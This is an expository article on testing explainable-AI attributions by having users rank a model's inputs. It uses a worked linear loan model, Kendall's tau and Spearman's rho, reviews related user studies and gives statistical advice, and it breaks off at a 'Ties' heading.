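# Testing explanations of AI models by asking users to rank the model's inputs

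## How the ranking test works and what it assumes

The AI models discussed here take several pieces of information about a case, called inputs or features, and return a prediction. A bank's model, for example, might take an applicant's income and debts and return a risk score. When a model is a short formula, anyone can see how the inputs produce the output. But many current models contain millions of internal numbers, and reading them doesn't show how the model works. Researchers in explainable AI try to explain such models, usually after training has finished.

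An attribution is a number that measures how much one input contributed to a model's output. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) count attributions among the most common explanations in use and describe their expected benefit, which is that people who see what drives a prediction will understand how the model decides. The ranking test is one way to check whether they do. A researcher shows people an explanation, asks them to rank the inputs by their importance to the model, and compares their ranking with the one given by the attributions.

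### Attributions and a loan example

In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) define an attribution as a list of each input's contribution relative to a baseline input. They reason that people who blame an outcome on a cause have the absence of that cause in mind, and the baseline represents that absence. The baseline might be an all-black image for a photograph, and the average applicant is a sensible choice for a loan application.

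Take a lender whose model multiplies each of five inputs by a fixed weight and adds the results to a constant of 0.26. The output is a risk score, and the lender rejects anyone who scores above 0.60. Assume also that the five inputs are independent, so that knowing one gives no information about the others. (Income and debt would hardly be independent among real applicants, but the assumption keeps the arithmetic clean.) One rejected applicant looks like this:

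| Input | Weight | This applicant | Average applicant | Attribution | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 0.20 per payment | 3 | 1 | +0.40 | 0.40 |
| Debt | 0.025 per $1,000 | $18,000 | $8,000 | +0.25 | 0.25 |
| Income | −0.01 per $1,000 | $70,000 | $50,000 | −0.20 | 0.20 |
| Amount requested | 0.02 per $1,000 | $15,000 | $10,000 | +0.10 | 0.10 |
| Age of account | −0.01 per year | 11 years | 6 years | −0.05 | 0.05 |

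Each attribution is the weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the average value, or $w_j(x_j - E[x_j])$. This applicant missed two more payments than average, and each missed payment adds 0.20 to the score, so missed payments contribute 0.40. Income has a negative attribution because the applicant's above-average income lowered the score.

The five attributions add up to 0.50, the difference between this applicant's score (0.80) and the average score (0.30). *The Explanation Game* (2019) calls attributions "additive" when they sum to the difference between the output and some reference output, and gives the average output as a typical reference. *Interprétabilité des modèles* (2020), a French survey with an application to insurance, gives a short proof that attributions for linear models have this property. The constant appears in both the applicant's score and the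 average score, so it cancels, and only the weighted differences remain.

Three attribution methods are common in this literature. SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), reveals the inputs one at a time, measures how much each one changes the expected output, and averages these changes over every possible order. LIME, from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin's *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), runs the model on many altered versions of a case and fits a simple linear model to the results, giving the most weight to the versions closest to the original. Integrated Gradients, from Sundararajan and colleagues, moves in a straight line from the baseline to the actual case and adds up how sensitive the output is to each input along the way.

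In the loan model, SHAP starts from the expected score before anything is known about the applicant, which is 0.30. Learning of the three missed payments raises it to 0.70, the debt raises it to 0.95, the income lowers it to 0.75, the amount requested raises it to 0.85, and the age of the account lowers it to 0.80. In a linear model with independent inputs, revealing the inputs in any other order gives the same five changes, which is why Lundberg and Lee can reduce SHAP to the weight-times-difference formula in this case. Their corollary gives the model's constant, 0.26 here, as the starting value, but the sum is correct only if the starting value is the average prediction, 0.30. Integrated Gradients gives the same five numbers if the average applicant is the baseline, because a linear model's sensitivity to each input is the same everywhere. On more complicated models, attribution methods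 often disagree.

The table covers a single applicant, so it describes local importance. Someone who had missed exactly one payment, like the average applicant, would get an attribution of zero for missed payments, although the model and its weight of 0.20 would be the same. Global importance is importance over many predictions. A common way to compute it is to average the absolute values of an input's SHAP values over all cases, which keeps positive and negative contributions from cancelling. *Feature-Based Explainability of Transformer Scoring Models* (2026) ranks the features of student writing in this way for an automated scoring system. Ribeiro and colleagues warn that inputs that matter globally may not matter in a given case, and vice versa.

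A rejected applicant wants the local kind, while a regulator looking for bias across thousands of decisions wants the global kind. Researchers can ask about either kind in a user study. The question list for *TalkToModel* (2022), a system that answers questions about a model in ordinary language, includes both. One question is whether glucose mattered more than age for one person's diabetes prediction, and another is which three inputs mattered most for everyone over 30 with a body mass index above 35.

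### From explanation to score

Suppose a participant sees the five loan attributions as a bar chart. The researcher then asks her to rank the inputs by their importance to the model's score for this applicant. She puts missed payments first, then income, debt, amount requested, and age of account.

The researcher builds the reference ranking by sorting the attributions by size, ignoring their signs. The resulting order is missed payments, debt, income, amount requested, and age of account. Income comes third even though it worked in the applicant's favour. The participant has swapped debt and income but has the other nine of the ten pairs in the right order, which gives a Kendall's tau of 0.8 on a scale from −1 to 1. The researcher repeats this with other applicants and participants and averages the scores.

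The test asks users for an order, even though the attributions are exact numbers, and order is close to what practitioners say they use. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who worked with attribution methods daily. The set of top inputs was the most critical information for 21 of them, 18 looked carefully at the order within that set, and 16 checked the relative order of particular inputs, such as whether salary outweighed credit score in a loan approval. All but one thought that the raw numbers from different methods were not comparable. The sample is narrow, since the interviewees all worked at three American companies, and a loan applicant may well want something else from an explanation.

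De Heuvel, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Immersive Explainability*, ran the test with a robot in virtual reality. A neural network steered the robot through a room with five obstacles, using the robot's goal position and 15 distance readings from a laser scanner. The researchers computed how much a small change in each reading would alter the robot's forward speed. They dropped the sign, rescaled the values to run from 0 to 1, and defined each obstacle's importance as the highest value among the laser beams that hit it. The explanation was a white outline around each obstacle, thicker for the more important ones.

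The 24 participants watched the robot move for three seconds and saw the stopped scene for one more second. They then pointed at the obstacles in order, from most to least important to the robot. Each participant did this for 48 scenes, in four blocks of 12, one for each combination of showing or hiding the outlines and showing or hiding the laser beams. Average tau was 0.52 with the outlines and 0.42 without them, a statistically significant difference. Participants reached most of the 0.52 without the outlines, so crediting the outlines with the whole score would overstate their effect.

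The ranking test scores people on how closely their rankings match the attributions. *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations* (2023) made a similar comparison but scored the explanations instead. Three analysts rated the importance of each feature of a transaction from 0 to 4, and an explanation scored well if it used the features they had rated highly. This measures plausibility, meaning how closely an explanation matches what people think ought to matter.

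### Three kinds of evaluation

In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017), Doshi-Velez and Kim draw a still widely used distinction between three ways to evaluate explanations. The three ways differ in who takes part and how close the task is to real work.

In application-grounded evaluation, domain experts do the real task or a shortened version of it. For the loan model, this would mean giving loan officers actual applications, with and without explanations, and counting how many of the model's mistakes they catch. Doshi-Velez and Kim regard this as strong evidence because it directly tests what the system is for. But it is slow and expensive, and it takes experts away from their other work.

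Human-grounded evaluation uses people, often without special training, on a simpler task that is meant to keep the essence of the real one. The paper's examples include forward simulation, in which people see an input and an explanation and predict the model's output, whether or not that output is right. In another example, people say what would have to change in the input for the model to reach a different result. Ranking inputs is not among the listed examples, but it fits the description. The robot study clearly fits too, because its participants were mostly new to robotics and ranking furniture by its influence on a robot is not a task people do in their jobs.

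Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no participants. To test an explanation's correctness, which is how closely it reflects what drives the model's output, a researcher might alter the inputs with the largest attributions and check that the output changes a lot. This kind of evaluation can also use rankings. *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools* (2026) describes an experiment in which language models, rather than people, ranked the inputs of a credit model. Kendall's tau was used to compare their rankings with a reference ranking, as in the robot study, but here the score does not measure what a human user has learned.

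Most work on explanations still evaluates them without people, according to Baer and colleagues, partly because user studies take time and money. That explains much of the ranking test's appeal. The test shows real people a real explanation, needs no loan officers, and produces a number that researchers can compare across conditions. But Doshi-Velez and Kim point out that for any simplified task, someone has to show which features of the real task it must preserve, and they list this among the field's open problems.

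### The argument behind the test

What a researcher observes in a ranking test is that two lists agree to some degree. The claim that interests everyone else is that the explanation is useful, meaning that it improves something its user needs to do, compared with having no explanation. Getting from the lists to the claim takes four premises:

1. The reference ranking says what the model relies on.
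2. The participant ranking expresses a belief about the model.
3. The explanation caused that belief.
4. The belief helps the user do something they need to do.

*Conclusion: the explanation is useful.*

Premise 1 is about the attribution method and the model, so whether it is true does not depend on anyone taking the test. In the loan example, the premise is that the model relied most on missed payments, then on debt, and so on down to the age of the account. De Heuvel and colleagues adopt this premise when they call the order computed from their attributions the "ground truth".

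Premise 2 is that the participant answered the question she was asked, which is about this lender's model. She might instead have listed what she thinks a fair lender should consider, or copied the order of the bars from the chart without forming any view of the model.

Premise 3 is a causal claim. A participant may already have believed that lenders care most about missed payments, in which case she learned nothing from the explanation about the top of the list. A study can address this premise by including a condition without explanations, as the robot study did with its blocks without outlines.

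Premise 4 concerns the user's purpose, which the ranking task leaves out. A rejected applicant may want to know what to change before applying again. A loan officer has to decide when to overrule the model, and a developer wants to find out whether something is wrong with the data. To test the premise, a researcher has to add a task that reflects a purpose like these. Weber (2025) did so on a small scale in *Explainability for Embedding AI*. The 21 participants, most of them computer science students, used LIME and SHAP on a model of house prices. They named the model's three most important inputs in order and also looked for faults that Weber had planted in the data.

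Studies differ in how much of the argument they rely on. De Heuvel and colleagues conclude from the higher tau that participants came to better understand which objects mattered to the robot. That conclusion relies on the first three premises but doesn't extend to the fourth, since participants didn't have to do anything with the robot after ranking the obstacles.

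## What users are asked to rank

In a ranking task, participants rank a model's inputs by their importance to that model. The reference ranking sorts the same inputs by $|a_j|$, where $a_j$ is the attribution of input $j$. The loan model has five inputs, so there are 120 possible rankings.

It matters that users are asked to rank the inputs by their importance to the model. *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* had clinicians rank the features they thought indicated that a patient was at high risk, which is a question about medicine. A doctor could answer it very well and still disagree with the model.

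Even with the model named, researchers have several choices to make, and each one changes what a high score means.

### One applicant or all applicants

Questions about local and global importance can differ by only a few words. *Why not both?* (2023), a study of how people work with an AI model, included both kinds in a multiple-choice test. Participants picked which of eight features had the greatest influence on the model's predictions "in general", and then which had the greatest influence on its prediction for one person, a married man of 54 who worked in sales.

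The two questions can have different answers in the loan model too. Suppose applicants differ from the mean, on average, by $30,000 in income, one missed payment, $5,000 in debt, $5,000 in the amount requested and four years in the age of the account. Multiplying these differences by the weights gives a global importance of 0.30 for income, 0.20 for missed payments, 0.125 for debt, 0.10 for the amount requested and 0.04 for the age of the account. Income ranks first, although it was third for the rejected applicant. A participant who correctly gives the global order when the researcher wanted the local one gets a Kendall's tau of 0.6.

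*Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (2021), a survey of user studies, describes three ways researchers obtain global importance. They take it from the trained model (for instance, from its coefficients), compute it afterwards with a separate method, or make up the values by hand. A ranking test with made-up values can show how well people read a display, but not how well they understand a model, because the values don't come from one.

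### The whole order or the top of it

Users can reasonably rank five inputs, but ranking fifty is tedious, so many researchers ask for only part of the ranking. *Why not both?* asked only for the most and the least influential feature. *TalkToModel* included questions about the position of a single input, such as where age ranked in the prediction for one patient.

A top-three question tests whether participants know which inputs influenced the prediction most, but not whether they know which inputs barely affected it. This matters to some users. A regulator, for example, may want to know that people understand how little the applicant's postcode counts. The question about the least influential feature tests this, but with eight options a random guess is right one time in eight, so a single answer is weak evidence about any one person.

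Another option is to ask for ratings. In *Alterfactual Explanations* (2022), the model had three features (parchment colour, word count and year of creation). After predicting the model's outputs, participants rated on a five-point scale how far they agreed that each feature was relevant to its decision. Unlike a strict ranking, ratings let a participant answer that two inputs matter equally or that one doesn't matter at all. In a strict ranking of the lender's inputs, a participant would have to put the age of the account fifth whether they thought the model ignored it or gave it a little weight.

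### Size or direction

The reference ranking ignores signs, but a participant might reasonably take "important to the rejection" to mean "pushed towards rejection". She would then rank missed payments first, followed by debt, amount requested and age of account, with income last because it lowered the score the most. Her ranking would be correct under that reading, but it would score 0.6 against the reference ranking.

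Clear instructions can prevent that misreading, but ranking inputs by size still doesn't show direction, which is a more serious limitation. A participant could wrongly believe that the lender held the applicant's high income against him, rank income third, and still get a perfect score. To catch the error, the researcher has to ask about direction separately.

### With the explanation on screen or without it

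If the five loan attributions appear as a bar chart, sorted from longest bar to shortest, and the chart stays on the screen while the participant ranks the inputs, she can copy the labels from top to bottom. Her tau will be 1 even if she can't read the language the labels are in. Premise 2 of the argument behind the test then fails, because her ranking doesn't express a belief about the model.

Shuffling the bars makes the user compare their lengths, which still tests chart reading. Removing the chart before the user answers tests memory instead, and five labels aren't hard to remember for a minute.

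Letting participants look up the answer is reasonable when a study tests how easy the answer is to find. The *TalkToModel* study had participants answer questions with either its system or a conventional dashboard in front of them, to compare how easily they could find the answers with each. The two blocks of questions used different numbers to discourage memorisation. A good result in this study means that the tool is easy to consult, which is a narrower claim than that its users understand the model.

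### The same case or a new one

A researcher can rule out copying by asking about a case that the participant hasn't seen explained. Suppose a second applicant has missed one payment, owes $12,000, earns $20,000, requests $20,000 and has had an account for one year. The model gives a score of 0.95 and the lender rejects this applicant too. But the attributions are now +0.30 for income, +0.20 for the amount requested, +0.10 for debt, +0.05 for the age of the account and zero for missed payments. A participant who repeated the order memorised from the first applicant would get a tau of −0.2.

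The four versions of the loan question have four different correct answers:

| What the participant ranks | Correct order | Tau with the first row |
|---|---|---|
| First applicant, by size | Missed payments, debt, income, amount requested, age of account | 1 |
| First applicant, by push towards rejection | Missed payments, debt, amount requested, age of account, income | 0.6 |
| All applicants, by size | Income, missed payments, debt, amount requested, age of account | 0.6 |
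| Second applicant, by size | Income, amount requested, debt, age of account, missed payments | −0.2 |

In this model, a participant can work out the last row from the first applicant's chart if she also knows both applicants' details and the averages. She can divide each attribution by the first applicant's distance from the average to get the weight (0.40 divided by 2 missed payments is 0.20), then multiply the weight by the second applicant's distance. Few people will do this in their heads, but a rough version is possible, and it requires some grasp of how the model works.

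The calculation depends on the model being linear. In a neural network, the attributions for one case may not determine those for another. A participant could then score low on new cases through no fault of her own, because the explanation didn't contain the necessary information. Ranking inputs for a new case is close to forward simulation, in which the participant predicts the output itself.

### A robot whose true weights are known

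All these versions need attributions for the answer key. Sanneman and Shah (2021), in *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration*, proposed a set of tests that don't. The tests are about a robot's reward function, the formula the robot uses to score outcomes. The reward functions they consider are linear, meaning each feature of the situation has a weight. A delivery robot might gain 5 points per parcel delivered, lose 2 per minute and lose 10 per collision.

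The researchers have in mind a robot that tries to infer what a person wants by interacting with her. If she can see what it has wrongly inferred, she can correct it faster, so the researchers want to know how well people understand the robot's current reward function after various kinds of explanation. The experimenters have this function, so they can get the correct answer from it without SHAP or any other attribution method.

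The proposal has four measures. In the free response measure, participants describe in their own words which factors the robot uses and how important each one is relative to the others. A researcher codes each description as a set of features $F_H$ and a set of pairwise comparisons of weights $W_H$, such as "parcels weigh more than minutes". The robot's own features and comparisons are $F_R$ and $W_R$. The score is the overlap between the two collections, divided by everything that appears in either of them:

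$$FR = \frac{(F_H \cup W_H) \cap (F_R \cup W_R)}{(F_H \cup W_H) \cup (F_R \cup W_R)}$$

(Each set in the formula stands for the number of items in it.) Feature sub-selection, the second measure, uses the same formula. Participants get a list of possible features, only some of which the robot uses. They select the ones they think are relevant and give them relative weights.

The proposal's overlap score takes ranking into account but behaves differently from tau. The loan participant who swapped income and debt named all five features and got nine of the ten comparisons right. Her answer shares those 14 items with the correct one, out of 16 that appear in either, so she would score 0.875, against a tau of 0.8. Someone who names only missed payments and debt, in the right order, has 3 of the 15 correct items and no wrong ones, and scores 0.2. Someone who lists all five features in exactly the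 reverse order shares 5 items out of 25, and also scores 0.2. The score therefore doesn't distinguish the person who knows a little about the model from the one who has the order backwards.

The third measure, preference elicitation, drops the question about features. Participants see several paths the robot could take and choose the one that is best by the robot's reward function. If $q_H$ is the set of their answers and $q_R$ the set of correct answers, the score is the share they got right:

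$$PE = \frac{|q_H \cap q_R|}{|q_R|}$$

For the fourth measure, best demonstration, the participant produces a path herself. Let $R(\xi^*)$ be the reward of the best possible path and $R(\xi^H)$ the reward of hers:

$$BD = 1 - \frac{R(\xi^*) - R(\xi^H)}{R(\xi^*)}$$

This simplifies to $R(\xi^H)/R(\xi^*)$, the fraction of the best possible reward that her path earns. Sanneman and Shah treat all four measures as normalised, but this one is normalised only if the rewards are positive. If the best path earned −10 and hers earned −20, she would score 2.

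Sanneman and Shah then add up the measures. $F = FR + FS$ covers knowledge of the features and their weights, $P = PE + BD$ covers knowledge of the behaviour that follows from them, and $C = F + P$ is the total. Keeping $F$ and $P$ apart is the most useful part of the design because, as they point out, people may understand every feature and weight and still be unable to turn them into a good plan. A ranking task measures something close to $F$ and leaves out $P$.

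Premise 1 is much safer when the true weights are known, but the correct order can still be unclear. The formula compares signed weights, so the delivery robot's −10 for a collision ranks last, below its −2 for each minute, even though avoiding collisions is the robot's top priority. Ranking the weights by absolute value would put collisions first, but only if time is measured in minutes. If it is measured in hours, the time penalty becomes 120 points, the largest weight, although the robot behaves the same way. A researcher has to put the features on a comparable scale before the order of the weights means much.

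Sanneman and Shah planned to compare several kinds of explanation in four settings, from a simple grid world to a navigation task that also involved monitoring another robot on rocky ground. They expected direct statements about features to work better in simple settings and demonstrations of behaviour to work better in complex ones. The 2021 paper contains no results; experiments on reward explanations came later.

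### Ranking a model's outputs

Several published studies have people produce a ranking, compare it with a computed result, and report a correlation, but don't test whether people know which inputs a model relies on. They are easy to mistake for ranking tests from the abstract alone.

Search engines return documents in order of relevance to a query. *RankSHAP* (Chowdhury, Zick and Allan, 2024) introduces a method of the same name for attributing that order to individual words. In its user study, 30 participants each worked through ten sets of five short passages. For each set, they saw a bar chart of word attributions, put the passages in order from most to least important, and guessed the query. The attributions for each set came from one of five sources chosen at random: RankSHAP, three competing methods, or a random number generator. The study used tau to compare each participant's order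 with the search model's, and GPT-4 to measure how similar the guessed query was to the real one.

| Attributions shown | Order of passages (tau) | Guessed query (similarity, 0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.23 | 0.30 |
| EXS | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| RankLIME | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| RankingSHAP | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| RankSHAP | 0.56 | 0.69 |

The search model ranks the passages, so participants were predicting its output, which makes the study a kind of forward simulation. The attributions were the explanation being tested, and the answer key was the model's own ranking of the passages. A ranking test on the same model would have asked participants which words mattered most to the model's output.

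Only part of the 0.56 is due to RankSHAP, since people in the random condition, who saw meaningless charts, still reached 0.23. Chowdhury and colleagues suspect that these people relied on what they already thought about the topics. The paper also overstates RankSHAP's lead. It reports a 19.1% improvement over the strongest baseline, which matches the gap to RankLIME, but the strongest baseline was RankingSHAP, which RankSHAP beat by about 8%. For the guessed queries, the paper reports an advantage of at least 30.9% over every other method, but the averages in its table show an advantage of 19% over RankingSHAP.

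### Ranking agents and their abilities

In *How Do People Rank Multiple Mutant Agents?*, Dodge, Anderson and colleagues (2022) asked ten participants to rank six AI agents from best to worst, an exercise they called "the Ranking Task". The agents played a game like noughts and crosses on a nine-by-four board, with four in a row to win. The researchers trained one agent and made five worse ones, the "mutants", by adding random noise to one layer of its neural network. They determined the true order with a tournament of 1,000 games between each pair of agents. The best agent won 4,470 of its 5,000 games and the worst won 503.

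Ten participants watched games and could consult three kinds of chart that showed how an agent had scored each possible move. Two participants ranked all six agents perfectly. Overall, there were 31 misplacements, 23 of them by a single place. Seven people correctly placed the best agent and seven the worst, but participants misplaced the two in the middle much more often. Since everyone had the charts, the study can't show how much the charts helped.

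The correct ranking here depends on how well each agent plays, so a participant could get it right by counting wins, without knowing what the agents pay attention to. However, Dodge and colleagues' idea of an explanation's "resolution", the smallest difference it allows a viewer to detect, also applies to inputs. In the loan example, missed payments (0.40) and the age of the account (0.05) are easier to tell apart than debt (0.25) and income (0.20). A participant who confuses debt and income may still have a good general picture of the model.

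Similarly, *The Impact of Explanations on AI Competency Prediction in VQA* (2020) asked users to rank what an AI that answered questions about images was good at, then correlated their rankings with its actual performance. The correlation rose over the session both with and without explanations, though slightly faster with them, so here too users could learn what the AI was good at by watching it succeed and fail.

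### People's own marks as the answer key

Other studies also collect people's judgments of how important the inputs are, as a ranking test does, but the researchers grade the explanation against those judgments. Mohseni, Block and Ragan (2021), in *Quantitative Evaluation of Machine Learning Explanations*, built a benchmark of this kind for images and texts. Ten people marked each item. For a photograph of a cat, they outlined the areas that best explained why it was a picture of a cat, and for a film review, they selected the words that made it positive or negative. The researchers combined the ten sets of marks into a map that gives more weight to the parts more people chose. An explanation scores well if its importance map is close to the human one.

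Mohseni and colleagues state that the benchmark doesn't measure how faithful an explanation is to the model. Suppose a classifier recognises cats by the sofas they sit on. An explanation that highlights the sofa is correct, but the benchmark would give it a low score because nobody marked the sofa. The fraud analysts in *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations* played the same role as the ten markers.

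The human marks predict, to some extent, whether people like an explanation. Mohseni and colleagues had 200 people rate heat maps for pictures of cats and dogs on a scale from 1 to 10. The ratings correlated at 0.43 with closeness to the human marks and at 0.27 with closeness to a plain outline of the animal. Raters also penalized heat maps more for missing part of the animal than for extending into the background. These results are evidence about plausibility, which is not what a ranking test is supposed to measure.

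### Ranking the reasons for one's own choices

*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) has the materials closest to those needed for the ranking test, since it includes both participants' rankings of inputs and SHAP values to compare them with. Participants chose which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, making 60 choices in each of up to five sessions. Eight features described each patient, including years on the waiting list, number of child dependents and past violent crimes. Participants who completed all five sessions then ranked the features by their influence on their own decisions. They also rated, on a seven-point scale, how strongly an increase in each feature counted for or against a patient.

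For the comparison, the researchers fitted a simple statistical model of each participant's choices and computed SHAP values for that model. Participants saw no explanations, and a mismatch could arise because people misjudge their own reasons or because the fitted model describes them badly. On average, participants also changed their answer to a repeated scenario between 6% and 20% of the time.

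Keswani and colleagues report distances between the stated and computed importances instead of tau. They sorted participants into four groups by how stable their choices and fitted models were. The distance between stated and computed ranks didn't differ significantly among the groups. With ratings, the difference was borderline (p = 0.05), and the distance was largest for people who answered repeated scenarios consistently. Those people seemed to use few features when choosing but reported that more features mattered.

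Other work on preferences suggests caution about the orders people state. In *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (2024), users ordered features by importance to themselves, and a system called OPEN separately learned numerical weights for the same features. The weights predicted users' preferences better than the users' own orderings did, and better than OPEN's weights reduced to an order. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) compared the priorities people set on sliders with the AI responses they rewarded. Adding the sliders to a model fitted to everyone's ratings didn't improve its predictions of how a person would order new responses (accuracy changed by −0.23 percentage points, 95% interval −0.45 to 0). Both studies tested how well people know their own preferences, so they don't show that people are equally poor at ranking what matters to a model. But the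 OPEN result does show how much information can be lost when weights are reduced to an order.

### Studies of the exact design

With these cases set aside, few studies remain in which users rank a model's inputs and researchers score the rankings against attributions with tau or Spearman's rho, another common rank correlation. A far from exhaustive search found none that did this without also collecting questionnaire ratings.

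The study closest to a ranking task is *Evaluation of Human-Understandability of Global Model Explanations using Decision Tree* (2023), which was conducted online and used a model of heart disease. Participants marked which patient features they assumed contributed to the model's prediction, both before and after seeing an explanation. The researchers computed how much the marks had changed and how far the final ones were from the correct answer. For a decision tree, which reaches its prediction through a series of yes-or-no questions, the correct answer was every feature on the path that the patient's case followed. For a global explanation, it was every feature in the tree. Asking before and after is a strength because it separates what people learned from what they had assumed. But each mark is a yes or a no, and the researchers acknowledge that their measures don't capture relative importance.

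*Prompt-Sensitive Decision Behavior of Large Language Models* uses this scoring method with a language model in place of users. The model ranked 18 clinical features used to predict deaths in intensive care after a brain haemorrhage, and the researchers correlated its rankings with SHAP-based ones. Spearman's rho ranged from 0.32 to 0.47 across four ways of writing the prompt, and only the highest value was statistically significant.

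## Scoring a ranking with Kendall's tau

Kendall's tau compares two rankings one pair of inputs at a time. A pair is concordant if the participant and the reference ranking put it in the same order, and discordant if they put it in opposite orders. With $n$ inputs there are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs. If $C$ of them are concordant and $D$ are discordant, then

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

Suppose another participant sees the explanation for the first loan applicant and ranks the inputs as debt, missed payments, amount requested, income, age of account. The reference ranking is missed payments, debt, income, amount requested, age of account. Five inputs make ten pairs. The participant orders eight pairs correctly and reverses two, putting debt above missed payments and amount requested above income. Tau is therefore (8 − 2)/10, or 0.60.

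Tau is easier to interpret when converted into the share of pairs in the right order, which is $(1 + \tau)/2$. A tau of 0.60 means that 80% of pairs are in the right order. Ignoring ties, participants in the robot study had about 71% of pairs in the right order without the outlines and about 76% with them. Krishna and colleagues use the same measure, which they call "pairwise rank agreement", to compare two explanations.

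### Why Spearman's rho gives a different number

Spearman's rho uses positions instead of pairs. If $d_j$ is the difference between the two positions of input $j$, then

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_j d_j^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

The participant put four inputs one place off and the age of the account in the correct place. The squared differences add up to 4, so rho is 1 − 24/120, or 0.80.

Both statistics run from −1 to 1, but their values are not directly comparable. The same answer here has a rho of 0.80 and a tau of 0.60 because the two statistics weight reversed pairs differently. With five inputs, each reversed pair lowers tau by 0.2. It lowers rho by 0.1 times the number of places between the two inputs in the reference ranking, so a reversed pair of neighbours lowers rho by 0.1, and a reversed pair made up of the first and last inputs lowers it by 0.4. This participant reversed two pairs, both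 of them neighbours, which lowered tau by 0.4 and rho by 0.2.

Someone who ranks the inputs in the order debt, income, missed payments, amount requested, and age of account also reverses two pairs and gets a tau of 0.60. But missed payments and income are two places apart in the reference ranking, so rho falls to 0.70. Rho is the better choice if a researcher wants to penalise large misplacements more than small ones. Tau is easier to explain because it translates directly into a percentage of pairs.

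### What guessing produces

Someone who knows nothing about the lender's model and orders the five inputs at random is equally likely to give any of the 120 possible orders. Each negative value of tau has as many orders as the positive value of the same size, so the breakdown below covers only the orders with a tau of zero or more.

| Tau | Orders with this tau | Chance of guessing this well or better |
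|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1 | 0.8% |
| 0.8 | 4 | 4% |
| 0.6 | 9 | 12% |
| 0.4 | 15 | 24% |
| 0.2 | 20 | 41% |
| 0 | 22 | 59% |

A single ranking is very weak evidence of what a participant knows, because guessing can produce a high score. Random rankings have an average tau of 0, with a standard deviation of 0.41. The participant scored 0.60, but 14 of the 120 possible orders score at least that high, so about 12% of people guessing at random would do as well or better.

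The tau of a random guess has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2(2n+5)/(9n(n-1))}$, which is 0.64 for three inputs and 0.25 for ten. A tau of 0.6 or higher is therefore much harder to reach by luck on ten inputs than on three, and scores from cases with different numbers of inputs aren't directly comparable.

Averaging over many answers soon rules out luck, since the mean of 100 independent guesses about the loan model has a standard deviation of only 0.04. But a mean above chance doesn't show that an explanation worked. The robot study had five obstacles, so guesses there would follow the same distribution as in the table. Its 24 participants each ranked the obstacles in 24 scenes without outlines, and the mean of 576 guesses would have a standard deviation of about 0.02. The participants' actual mean was 0.42, far better than chance, before they had seen any explanation for those scenes.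 This is presumably because people can easily guess that a robot responds to an obstacle it is about to hit.

The test therefore needs a condition without explanations, and detecting a difference between the two conditions takes a fairly large study. If each person gave one answer and answers varied as much as guesses do, a researcher would need about 260 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.10 in average tau at the usual 5% significance level. This is one reason researchers ask each person to rank the inputs for several cases.

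### Pooling several answers from each user

When each user gives several answers, the safest procedure is to compute tau for each answer, average the taus for each user, and compare the users' averages. If every user did the task both with and without explanations, the researcher subtracts each user's average without explanations from their average with explanations and tests whether the differences are above zero.

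Averaging the participants' rankings before computing tau can hide their mistakes. Suppose three participants rank five inputs, and each swaps one pair of neighbours. One swaps the first and second inputs, another the second and third, and the last the third and fourth. Each participant gets a tau of 0.8. But the average positions of the inputs are 1.33, 2, 3, 3.67 and 5, which is the correct order, so the averaged ranking gets a tau of 1 even though no participant ranked the inputs correctly.

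Another mistake is to treat every answer as an independent observation. A user who misreads the chart will probably misread it every time. Suppose 30 users each rank the inputs for ten applicants, and two answers from the same user have a correlation of 0.3. The 300 answers then estimate the average about as precisely as 81 independent answers would (300/(1 + 9 × 0.3)). Treating all 300 as independent makes the margins of error about half as wide as they should be.

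Averaging within users solves that problem, but it ignores differences between the cases. Some applicants are easier to rank than others, and if a study uses only a handful, its result may not hold for the rest. A mixed-effects model deals with users and cases together. For user $i$ and case $c$, it takes the form

$$\tau_{ic} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 E_{ic} + u_i + v_c + \varepsilon_{ic}$$

where $E_{ic}$ is 1 if the user had an explanation and 0 otherwise, $u_i$ is how much better or worse than average this user is, $v_c$ is how easy the case is, and $\varepsilon_{ic}$ is leftover noise. The effect of the explanation is $\beta_1$. *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations* (2026) had a similar structure, with participants each rating twenty explanations, and the researchers analysed the ratings with lme4, a standard software package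 for such models. Taus can take the place of ratings, although with five inputs they have only eleven possible values, so it is sensible to check the result with a method that doesn't assume a bell curve.

A permutation test is one such method. If explanations made no difference, the labels "with explanation" and "without explanation" on a user's two averages would be interchangeable. The researcher randomly swaps or keeps each user's labels, recomputes the overall difference, repeats this several thousand times, and counts how often the shuffled difference is at least as large as the real one. The researcher must swap labels for whole users, because shuffling them among single answers would wrongly assume that the answers are independent.

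Tau can differ depending on whether it is computed over all items or within groups of similar items. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) ranked 90 sparse autoencoders, which are networks that break a language model's internal activity into readable features, by how interpretable they were and by how well they could steer the model. The study had no human participants. Tau between the two rankings was 0.30 over all 90 autoencoders. When the researchers computed tau within groups of autoencoders with matching sparsity and averaged the results, it fell to 0.17, with an interval that included zero. Part of the overall agreement may have come from differences between the groups.

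A ranking study runs a similar risk if the researcher puts all applicants' inputs into one list and correlates the users' ranks with the attributions. That would compare one applicant's debt with another applicant's income, a comparison no user made.

Wang and colleagues also report intervals for the single groups, but these need careful reading. Next to a tau of 0.42, for instance, stands an interval from −0.33 to 0.33. That is the range that random shuffling produces, so it shows what chance would give and not how precise the 0.42 is. For precision, a researcher running a ranking study can resample whole users with replacement and see how much the average moves. (Each user's own average is less precise still, which becomes a problem when researchers correlate it with questionnaire ratings.)

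### Ties

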